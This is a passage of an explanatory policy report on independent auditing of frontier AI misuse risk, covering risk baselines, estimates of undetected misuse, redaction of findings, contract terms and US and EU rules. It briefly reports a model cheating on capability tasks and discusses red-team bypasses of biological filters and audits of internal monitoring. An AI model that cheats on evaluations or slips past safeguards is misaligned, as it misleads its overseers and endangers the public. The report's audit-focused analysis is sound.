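*Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) notes that the framework defines the steps of an assessment but does not set exact criteria. Two auditors could therefore agree on every fact about the British attacks and still disagree about whether the added risk is acceptable.

A more serious objection concerns the choice of baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. It finds that developers don't consistently say which they use, though the choice can make a large difference. Suppose criminals commit 100 successful frauds a month with the tools of 2023, and each new model raises the number by 10% over the last. Using a post-AI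 baseline, every developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of 10%, even though there are 259 frauds a month after ten releases. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario.

Developers can report no marginal risk even when the danger is high. If three companies sell models that help equally with a fraud, withdrawing any one of them would not prevent the fraud, so each company can say that its model makes no difference. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that some safety frameworks now let a company weaken its safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

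Supporters of marginal risk reasonably reply that it helps to avoid restricting open models more strictly than alternatives with a similar balance of benefits and risks, an argument the trade association SIIA (2024) quotes from a US government report. GovAI also considers marginal risk easier to measure than total risk. An auditor should ask for both baselines, because a post-AI baseline helps a company decide whether withholding the model would prevent any harm, while a pre-AI baseline shows whether people are in more danger than they used to be. The pre-AI baseline will get harder to produce, though, because evaluators have to find people who can do the task without AI. Hong and colleagues already had to block AI tools for their internet-only group in 2025.

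A comparison made on release day can also go out of date, because users can retrain an open model or build it into a better agent. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that such a comparison doesn't settle how much harm will follow, but still recommends only light measures for open models well below the frontier. The British attacks are a reason for caution about this recommendation, since weaker models can also try default passwords.

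### Six detected cases

Suppose a developer reports that it detected six cases of serious misuse in six months, a rate of 12 a year. If it detects half of all cases, there are about 24 a year, and if it detects a tenth, there are about 120, but its report would be the same either way.

Six is also a small number, and chance could have made it higher or lower. If cases arise independently, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying average is about 2.2 to 13 detections per half-year.

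| Share of cases detected | Best estimate per year | Range from chance alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half | 24 | 9 to 52 |
| A tenth | 120 | 44 to 261 |

An auditor can estimate the share of misuse that a developer detects by planting test cases. For example, testers might imitate 20 misuse campaigns from ordinary accounts, without warning the investigators, who catch 10. The best estimate of the detection rate is 50%, but with only 20 trials the true rate could be anywhere from 27% to 73%. If the developer detected 12 real cases in a year, the total including undetected cases would then be between about 16 and 44. The estimate also depends on how realistic the imitations are, and real criminals may hide better than the testers do.

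She can also compare two lists. Suppose a security firm examines victims' computers and finds five campaigns that used the developer's model in the same six months. Two of them are among the six the developer found, so the developer caught 40% of the firm's cases. If it caught the same share of all campaigns, there were about 15 in those six months, or 30 a year. This estimate is very rough because the overlap is only two cases. It is also likely to be too low, because both the firm and the developer find clumsy attackers more easily than skilled ones. If they tip each other off, she can't use the overlap to estimate the total.

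The detection rate also affects how to interpret a trend in reported cases. If the developer hires more investigators and reports 12 cases in the next half-year, misuse may have doubled or detection may have improved. An auditor who marked the company down for the higher count would give it a reason to stop looking. It makes more sense to judge the company on the share of misuse it catches, and to use the estimate corrected for detection to judge the risk.

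### Open models and attacks that have never happened

For open models, there may be no developer's list to start from. Kapoor and colleagues explain that developers by default don't see how people use an open model, whether on their own computers, on rented servers or through a hosting service. Hosting services know which models they run, and developers may be able to arrange some monitoring with them, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

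RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (September 2026) noted that most documented criminal activity so far had used closed models. This may be partly because the developers of closed models document it. Evidence on open models has to come from elsewhere, such as victims' networks, servers that attackers leave exposed and computers that police seize. RUSI wants Britain to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open models before criminals use those models routinely.

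For the worst kinds of misuse, evaluators shouldn't wait for evidence of real attacks, because the purpose is to prevent them. Even if nobody has used AI to carry out a mass-casualty biological attack in the four years since ChatGPT came out, that record would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a horrifying average rate of more than three attacks every four years. If attacks happened at random at a rate of three every four years, there would still be a 5% chance of a four-year period with none. The models also changed so much over those years that the early models' record provides little evidence about the current risk.

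For biological misuse, auditors have to rely on capability tests, uplift trials and attacks on safeguards, supplemented by near misses such as a suspicious order that a DNA supplier refused, or a user who tried for weeks to get help with a pathogen. Near misses can show which step people attempt and where they get stuck. Auditors can't use them to reliably estimate the probability of an attack, because the people who come closest may leave no trace. A low rate of detected fraud shouldn't reassure auditors about biological misuse either, since the people, motives and obstacles are quite different.

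### Feeding the evidence back

Evidence of misuse is most useful when it changes the next assessment, starting with the threat model. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, drawing on a year of Anthropic's reports, argues that an attacker's apparent sophistication no longer reliably indicates how dangerous they are, because AI supplies skills that attackers once needed themselves. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-5.6 Sol assumed that the groups most likely to attempt the gravest cyberattacks lacked the skill, time, hardware or money. The British attacks don't refute this, because exploiting default passwords is much easier than attacking the banking system. But they give an auditor good reason to ask OpenAI which of those shortages still exist, and for which groups.

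The auditor may then need to give some tests more weight and add others. If criminals succeed by attacking many weak targets cheaply, a test on one well-defended network doesn't measure that threat. A better test might have the model attack 1,000 simulated small companies and compare how many it breaks into per $100 with how many an ordinary scanning program does. For influence operations, the Russian case suggests that a company that looks only for political posts will miss users who mainly write reports to their superiors.

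Past predictions need checking too. NIST advises developers to compare their measurements with real-world observations of similar models to learn what test scores mean in practice. The NCSC's forecasts show how hard predictions can be to score. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* quotes the NCSC's 2025 assessment that, up to 2027, AI would very probably increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing techniques rather than creating new ones. The NCSC also expected most groups to use commercial and open models. Both predictions fit what the NCSC reported in November 2026. But the quoted forecast gave no figure for the increase, so it would have been right whether attacks rose by 10% or tenfold.

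An auditor should ask for predictions that could turn out wrong. OpenAI's forecast of about 9 harassment violations per 100,000 replies is a good example because the company can measure the rate after launch. If the real rate were 30 per 100,000, the auditor would want to know why before trusting the same method to predict more serious violations. The test might have been unrepresentative, users might have behaved differently, or OpenAI might have changed its rules.

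Some evidence should trigger a new audit straight away. The contract can list the events in advance, so that nobody has to argue about them during a crisis:

- A real user defeats a safeguard that the last audit found adequate.
- Investigators confirm a kind of attack or attacker that the threat model left out.
- Misuse exceeds the developer's forecast by an agreed factor, after correction for changes in detection.
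- An outsider finds a serious case that the developer's own records should have revealed.
- The developer discovers that some of its logs are missing.

### What to ask about detection

Developers control the logs, so an auditor who reads only their published threat reports sees the cases they chose to publish. She needs the full list of cases, including the ones that staff closed without action, and answers to some specific questions:

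- Which products, customers and contractors does the monitoring leave out, and how long does the company keep the records?
- What share of planted cases do investigators catch, and who designed those cases?
- How did each real case come to light? If most began with a tip from outside, the company's own monitoring may be weak.
- How long did the misuse last before anyone noticed, and what did the user obtain in that time?
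- What would staff see if an attacker split the work between several accounts, or between this model and a competitor's?
- Did the rules for counting a case, the filters or the number of investigators change during the period?
- What evidence links each case to the model, and what could the attacker have done without it?
- Which social networks, DNA suppliers, banks and security agencies can report misuse to the company, and how quickly does someone answer them?

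## Reporting findings and handling secrets

By the end of an audit, an auditor may hold thousands of red-team transcripts, notes from private interviews and a list of misuse cases that the company never published. Most people who rely on her conclusion will see only her report. They need enough detail to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion, but she has to leave out evidence that would help an attacker.

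### What a report should contain

| Item | Why readers need it |
| --- | --- |
| The claim under test, and the results that would have refuted it | Showing that a model can do something dangerous doesn't show that customers can get it to |
| The model version, and the safeguards active during the test | The public may have a different version |
| Access and time, including requests that the developer refused | A week of attacks by people who can't see how the filter works is weaker evidence than a month by people who can |
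| Methods, including tools and computing budget | A bigger budget may raise the score |
| Results with their uncertainty, and a comparison with people | A score of 50% may be far above or far below an expert's |
| Checks for cheating, refusals and leaked questions | Any of these can distort a score |
| Conflicts of interest | Readers who can't see the evidence have to consider the evaluator's incentives |
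| What nobody tested | Readers may otherwise assume that the model passed |
| What someone removed, who decided and why | The cut may hide a dangerous method or an embarrassing result |

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also lists several of these items and gives examples of why they matter. When AISI gave a model ten times the budget for simulated network attacks, its performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. The report should describe a score like that as a lower bound on the model's ability. METR's first results suggested that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours once reviewers discounted the runs in which the model had cheated. Readers need both figures to see how much the estimate depends on the decision to discount those runs. OpenAI's list leaves out conflicts of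 interest and redactions, the two items from which readers would learn most about the developer's influence on a report.

### How much published reports leave out

The most detailed reporting standard for misuse tests is STREAM, which covers chemical and biological benchmarks. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria, some of them alternatives to one another, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. A system card earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. All the information has to be in the card itself, so a company gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the paper that introduced the test. STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a company could score well by describing a useless test in full detail.

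*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one test in the three cards met the criterion at least partly, and for eight, at least one test met it fully. No test met the other seven. Any single test met a much smaller share of the criteria. No test in Anthropic's card met more than 11 of 23, even partly, and none in Google's met more than 5 of 19. In OpenAI's card, one test met 11 of 20 and another met 8 of 22.

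Some of the omissions could mislead a reader about the risk. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress, but it used an easier format in which the model picks a single answer. When SecureBio ran the test in its own harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published that format only after OpenAI's card came out, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it. Google compared Gemini with earlier Gemini models but not with people. Reed and colleagues added the human scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the rest. None of the three companies stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusion.

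All three cards date from April to June 2025, before STREAM came out. Reed and colleagues, who helped write STREAM, had the impression that reporting was improving. They chose unusually open companies, and some others had published too little to score. More recent grades, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), still show a wide gap between companies. For information sharing, Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and the other six companies a D+ or lower. Those grades also reflect matters such as companies' positions on regulation, so they are only a rough guide to the quality of test reports.

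*Evaluation Cards* examined far more results in much less depth, using software to check which details accompanied each of 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, usually the limit on answer length or the "temperature", which controls how much a model's answers vary. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation the paper looked for.

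They also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases, though some of those differences may be due to chance. For 180 pairs that both developers and outsiders had covered, developers reported none of the basic settings, while outsiders reported 16.6% of them on average.

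Most of these benchmarks are unrelated to misuse, and the software may have missed settings published elsewhere. Still, an auditor who plans to rerun a developer's tests should ask for the settings in writing, because she probably won't find them published.

### Details that also help attackers

Companies could fix many of these omissions at no risk, for example by publishing the number of questions in a test. But some details would help both reviewers and attackers. SecureBio reported that a helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol could get past a commercial DNA screening program. A biologist would need to know the program, genetic sequence and method to check this, but the same details would help someone order that sequence illegally.

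In the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), AI companies sort the details of biological tests by who should see them:

1. The public can see the research question, the general method, the models tested, the main results and the study's limitations. It can also see an example task, with any hazardous parts blacked out.
2. Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers, can also see complete threat models, detailed methods and a full interpretation of the results.
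3. Only those responsible for protecting the model, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency, can see exploitable weaknesses, training data and private test sets.

Evaluators can share a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a preset time such as 12 months. This makes sense for a flaw in a filter, but a method for making a pathogen remains dangerous even after the developer fixes its product.

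The Forum also lets the results affect how much people publish. It reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim and there are fewer details to keep secret. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. The public then learns least about the most dangerous models, which may be unavoidable but is a good reason for somebody outside the company to see the unpublished findings.

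The Forum's members disagreed about whether to publish how testers got the best performance from a model. Many experts favored publishing, but the Forum put these details in the second tier and suggested that the public might get a rough account, such as the number of hours spent. Fourteen months later, OpenAI, in its playbook, asked evaluators to report how they drew out a model's abilities, subject to security concerns. An evaluator who follows the Forum strictly may leave out details that readers need to interpret a low score.

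### Who decides what to cut

The Forum doesn't name anyone to settle disputes over what belongs in which tier. In practice, whoever controls publication decides, and that is often the developer.

SecureBio keeps more control over what is withheld. It withholds material that is hazardous or is protected intellectual property. It decides what is hazardous by using BioTIER's list of requests that models should refuse, by consulting people from universities, civil society and governments, or both. Developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio also says whether its cuts materially affect the conclusions, and publishes corrections if it finds a mistake or changes its mind.

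These rules give readers much more protection than the Forum's tiers do. However, SecureBio wrote BioTIER itself, so it can decide what is hazardous without asking anyone else. Its rules also don't specify who settles disagreements between SecureBio and a developer over what counts as a trade secret. A Financial Express columnist proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold. The public record would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any cuts and any serious disagreement.

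McCaslin and colleagues suggest a more modest arrangement. If a developer considers a detail too sensitive to publish, it gives the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then states publicly what it could confirm. Under STREAM, the developer loses no points for the omission. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's AI Safety Institute also favours maximum transparency, with exceptions for details such as hazardous datasets and the workings of jailbreaks.

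### Contract terms that can bury a finding

An evaluator's contract may let the developer block her whole report, whatever her own redaction rules. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers. The testers needed written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI also treated anything they created or discovered with a model as confidential if that model was still unreleased on the proposed publication date. This rule applied to each version of a model separately, so a finding about a helpful-only version could apparently stay secret even after the public version was released.

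OpenAI said it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, have published reports after such a review. But the contract excerpts don't limit the reasons for which OpenAI may refuse publication. They also make the contract's terms confidential, so a tester might not have been free to tell readers about the restriction.

Developers also control their own system cards. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had the final say over which of an evaluator's findings appeared in its cards, although it showed evaluators its summaries first. To reduce bias, Homewood and colleagues suggest that the reviewer write the public summary, as often happens in finance. SecureBio gets a similar benefit by publishing its own report alongside the developer's. Readers can then see, for instance,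 that SecureBio's refusal figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were much lower than OpenAI's.

Evaluators who got deeper access in 2026 still accepted limits on what they could publish. CNA reported that after METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, so readers of the summary can't tell whether a technical detail or an entire finding is missing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

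In November 2026 Apollo got better terms, which thezvi quotes. Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, even evidence that supports a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

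The rule on what employees say is stricter. Apollo can't publish what staff tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo is studying whether models might subvert their developers, but a misuse auditor could be offered the same terms. If an engineer told the auditor that someone had switched off a biological filter for a week, but she couldn't confirm it from the logs and the developer refused to attest to it, she could report the refusal but not what the engineer said.

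This rule has some merit, because employees can be mistaken or bear a grudge, and a formal statement puts the company on record. But it gives the company the most control over facts that only its staff know. The three researchers OpenAI had dismissed argued that the arrangements make it easy for the company to keep things hidden. OpenAI told NPR, in a report that Boise State Public Radio carried, that assessors have a process for getting statements about what they learn informally.

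*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* discusses an even stronger power for the developer, an exit clause that would let it block publication of the findings but still require it to disclose the purpose and dates of the work. The clause might persuade a nervous company to let evaluators in. Readers would know that a report was missing, but not whether the company had suppressed it to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassment.

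A developer could bury a finding if the contract contains any of these terms:

- The developer can refuse publication for any reason.
- "Confidential information" includes the evaluator's own results, with no exception for conclusions.
- The evaluator can't tell readers that the developer removed something.
- The developer has no deadline for finishing its review.
- The evaluator can't publish what staff say without the developer's confirmation, and can't disclose that the developer refused to give it.

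Evaluators can also prevent readers from mistaking silence for approval. *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's public log of assessments, records that Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The entry doesn't describe how the model behaved, but it means nobody can honestly cite Apollo's involvement as an endorsement.

### One finding for three audiences

Brundage and colleagues want the developer's board, and sometimes regulators, to get the full audit report. They want the public to get a summary that the auditor vouches for.

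A developer claims that its biological filter covers every product. In 120 hours, a red team that includes biologists discovers that one business product doesn't filter text in one type of uploaded file. The team gets useful answers to 7 of 20 secret questions through this gap, though the audit criterion allowed only one. Records show that the gap was open for 41 days. Two employees tell the auditor in confidence that a manager knew about it and postponed the repair until after a launch, and internal emails confirm this. The company closes the gap, and the team gets no useful answers when it retries the method.

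| | Board | Regulator | Public | Reason for the cuts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test results | All 20 questions, which the auditor then retires, and the graded answers | Scores by subject | Total scores before and after the repair | The questions show which steps novices find hard |
| Method of attack | File type, wording and transcripts | The type of weakness; officials can read the transcripts at the auditor's office | "A gap in the filtering of uploaded files" | The method may work on other companies' products, and every copy could leak |
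| Product and dates | In full | In full | In full, after the repair | None needed, since customers should know |
| Possible misuse | Every suspicious account and its relevant conversations | Number of accounts, and details of serious cases | Number of accounts reviewed, and whether staff found misuse | Customers' privacy and any police investigation |
| The delayed repair | Emails and the manager's name | The manager's role, and the dates | That a manager knew and postponed the repair | The name adds little to the public's understanding of the failure |

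Even the board doesn't get the names of the two employees, because the emails prove the point without them and the employees could face retaliation. The public version might read:

> The auditor tested whether the developer's biological filter covered every product and found that one business product had a gap in its filtering of uploaded files for 41 days. Testers used the gap to get useful answers to 7 of 20 dangerous questions. With so few questions, the true share for similar ones could be anywhere from 15% to 59%. A manager knew about the gap and postponed the repair until after a launch. The developer has since closed the gap, and the same method no longer works, but the auditor did not have time to search for new methods. She removed details of the attack for security reasons, and the cuts do not change her conclusion.

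The published report would also say how many accounts staff had reviewed for misuse and what they found. The company would probably most like to cut the sentence about the manager, but that sentence would not help an attacker, so an auditor should be suspicious if the company cites security as a reason to remove it.

If the auditor has to wait for the repair before she publishes, the company can delay the report by delaying the repair. The contract should therefore set a date after which she can publish anyway, leaving out the method and, if necessary, the product's name. The Forum's example of 12 months seems too long, since a developer may replace the model several times in a year.

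### Whether openness can replace audits, or audits replace openness

One could argue that nobody would need auditors if developers published enough. Thousands of researchers could examine the evidence, whereas an audit depends on a handful of people the company may have chosen. McCaslin and colleagues make a good case that detailed publication lets experts spot mistakes and learn from one another's tests. Publishing also takes little extra work, since the developer already has most of the information.

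Brundage and colleagues point out that many of the details relevant to misuse have to stay confidential. Readers of a system card can't inspect the logs or find out what the company left out. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market, so outsiders could have studied everything Merck published in that time and still missed the danger.

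The opposite worry is that audits give companies an excuse to publish less. A company can answer an awkward question by saying that independent experts have reviewed the matter in confidence. STREAM's rule on sensitive details could make this easier, because a developer might call merely embarrassing details sensitive and find an accommodating outsider to agree. A confidential audit also protects the auditor from criticism. Raji and colleagues point out that when auditors publish their results, others can check their work.

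This second worry is more serious in practice, because a developer that wants to publish less can write the contract to allow that. An auditor can guard against it by comparing the developer's latest system card with earlier ones. If the developer used to publish the number of questions or the human scores and now refers readers to the audit instead, she should ask it to restore them before she lets it use her name.

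Raji and colleagues propose registering every audit report in a database, with summaries open to the public or to vetted people. They compare this to the US Food and Drug Administration, which publishes a summary of a medical device's safety and effectiveness but withholds confidential data. For AI, the register would be most useful if it listed each audit when the work began, so that a company could not commission several audits and disclose only the most favorable one.

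## What obliges a developer to act on findings

A public register would show that an auditor had found a problem, but it wouldn't make the developer fix it. OpenAI chose to fix the problem with screening evasion that SecureBio found in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, but SecureBio could not have delayed the launch if OpenAI had refused. Outsiders can't make any developer act unless someone with more power takes up their findings. That could be the developer's own board, a customer, a court, a licensed private auditor or a regulator.

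### What the White House accord promises

In 2023, seven AI companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, made commitments to the Biden administration, some of which called for third-party oversight. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

The accord that six companies signed with President Trump at the end of September 2026 is more specific. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four "layers". Each company will set up internal controls in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and an internal team will check that they work. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company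 fixes any problems.

The accord's test, "operating as intended", is narrow. If a company designs a filter to block only explicit requests for nerve agents, the filter can operate as intended and still let through a request that describes the same chemistry in other words. An auditor who kept to the accord's wording would have to pass that filter. In Homewood and colleagues' terms, the accord covers compliance but not adequacy.

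The accord makes both the internal team and the board committee responsible for getting problems fixed. The committee has more authority and can order a manager to repair a filter, but its directors also answer to shareholders, who lose money when a launch is delayed. Nothing in the four layers requires the company to publish the auditor's report or show it to a regulator. The timetable is also loose. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by 31 January 2027. A company that hires its auditor on the last permitted day, 31 December, could hold that meeting before the auditor has found anything.

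The accord is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* points out, and Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting without signing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to develop standards at their own regular meetings. A public promise can still have some legal force, because American consumer protection law forbids companies to deceive their customers. A company would take a legal risk by advertising an audit it never commissioned, but probably not by ignoring the results of one it did commission, unless it also told customers that the problem was fixed.

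### Customers, insurers and courts

A large customer can write into a contract what the accord leaves out. For example, a bank could require the developer to report any audit criterion it fails and fix the fault within 30 days, and could reserve the right to leave without penalty if the developer doesn't comply. In *United States*, Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advises companies to review their contracts with AI developers for new safety and reporting obligations.

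Customers don't have much reason to press developers about misuse. If a stranger uses the same model to design a pathogen, the customer suffers no more than anyone else. Some customers may even prefer a developer with light safeguards, because safeguards sometimes refuse harmless requests. Customers who do care have trouble telling good evaluators from bad ones. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, says clients cannot tell from outside whether a firm is equipped for the work. Government departments are probably the most promising source of pressure, since they are supposed to care about harm to the public. A department could refuse to buy from any developer that has not fixed a serious problem found in an evaluation.

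An insurer could require a developer to fix the problems an audit finds as a condition of coverage, but its influence depends on liability law. A victim who sued over an AI-assisted attack would generally have to show that the developer was careless and that this led to the harm. The developer would respond that a criminal made the decisive choice. An outside report could greatly weaken this defense. If an auditor warned in March that uploaded files bypassed the biological filter, and someone exploited that gap in an attack in May, the developer could hardly claim the attack was unforeseeable.

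But this also gives the developer a reason not to commission the report, or to have its lawyers commission it and then claim the report is confidential legal advice. A legal duty to have an audit and send the report to a regulator would remove most of that temptation.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a blueprint for governing frontier AI, calls liability the hardest part to define. It argues that liability for severe harms would attach consequences to the other obligations, but that the blueprint states it only as a principle and offers no workable standard. Such a standard would have to define reasonable care against misuse. A developer can't stop every criminal, so a court would need a way to distinguish a filter that failed despite serious effort from one that nobody had tested.

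### The laws already in place

Of the laws now in force, the EU's comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, but they can do the testing internally. Signatories to the voluntary Code of Practice also agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, unless it is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. They are also exempt if they searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't find anyone qualified, but then they have to allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk.

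The second exception could matter a lot for misuse, because few organisations can assess whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. But a signatory that uses either exception has to justify it to the European AI Office, the regulator for these models, and one that did use outside evaluators has to give the Office any available reports from them. Their findings can therefore reach a regulator with the power to act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand safety measures, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that doesn't sign, as Meta refused to in 2025, is subject to the same powers but can try to show compliance another way.

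California considered compulsory audits but did not adopt them. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the bill SB 1047 would have required developers to assess risks and adopt safeguards, subject to third-party auditing, before releasing a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies powers to verify the companies' claims.

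California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved with each new model. A developer that hardly uses them can apparently comply by saying so. But developers must follow their published frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if they don't. An outside evaluator who shows that a company skipped a promised test has therefore produced evidence for a possible lawsuit. Companies may respond by making vaguer commitments in later versions of their frameworks.

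New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows much the same design, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It doesn't require outside audits either. Illinois will be the first state to require them, with yearly compliance audits beginning in 2028. Until then, an American developer that refuses any outside evaluation probably breaks no law aimed at frontier AI, unless it has promised one in its framework.

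The state laws also cover only some kinds of misuse. California counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If criminals used a model to steal $5,000 from each of 100,000 families, the total loss of $500 million would still be too small to meet that definition.

### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A fourth proposal, the American AI Security Act, deals more directly with misuse.

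| Bill | Who checks | Against what | What follows a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | A third-party auditor every year; for the largest developers, also a licensed private verifier | The developer's own framework; for the largest, also whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk | Fines for breaches; an emergency order if the risk is imminent |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The new regulator's conditions for approval | No approval, so no release |
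| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Safety standards that the government sets | The Commerce Secretary can block the release |
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA) | Whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations |

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes two tiers of developers in the bill as introduced. Large developers, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own framework. They would have to publish a redacted report and send it to federal officials and to any state attorney general who asks to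 receive such reports. Very large developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to retain a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. Only this second group would be assessed on both compliance and the adequacy of its safeguards.

However, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a strange test for whether safeguards are adequate. In the version before the U.S. House of Representatives in July, safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose a developer expects its model to bring the world $50 billion in benefits a year, and the verifier thinks it adds a 1% yearly chance of an attack that would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the model passes, and it would still pass if the chance were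 4%. A verifier who specialises in biology also has no particular skill at estimating economic benefits, and the developer, which does have estimates, wants them to be high.

The definition of catastrophic risk partly settles an old argument over whether to judge a model's risk against what other models already provide. It excludes information that people can already get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer couldn't excuse dangerous information by pointing out that a rival's chatbot provides it too. But another clause covers weapons assistance only if it is "not publicly available", and a lawyer might argue that help from a free open model is publicly available. It would be better for Congress to resolve this than to leave it to a court.

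If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who can then suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day. For other breaches, the maximum is $1 million per violation per day. That would be a substantial penalty for a company that has only just reached the top tier, which earns about $4.6 million a day. For a company with ten times the revenue, it would be around 2% of daily income, and some managers might accept that to keep a launch on schedule.

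Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act would give findings the most force, because the government would do the testing itself and could block a release. But most of the act's measures would start only after 18 months. Its liability rules also seem to have been written for risks other than misuse, since they would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A model that gives a fraudster a fake invoice has done what its user intended, so the rules might do little for victims of misuse.

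The American AI Security Act gives the NSA 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. But MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would approve models by default, and opponents who couldn't repeal the law could weaken it by cutting the agency's budget.

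None of these bills is law, and any that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump, who prefers what he calls "self-policing", could veto any that pass. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer.

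Anthropic has also circulated its own bill to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the leaked bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. State law is also in dispute. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing their own new audit duties. In November, Trahan outlined a revision that would leave in place state laws that are more protective, though Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that she had not released the full text.

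### Licensed verifiers and the objection to them

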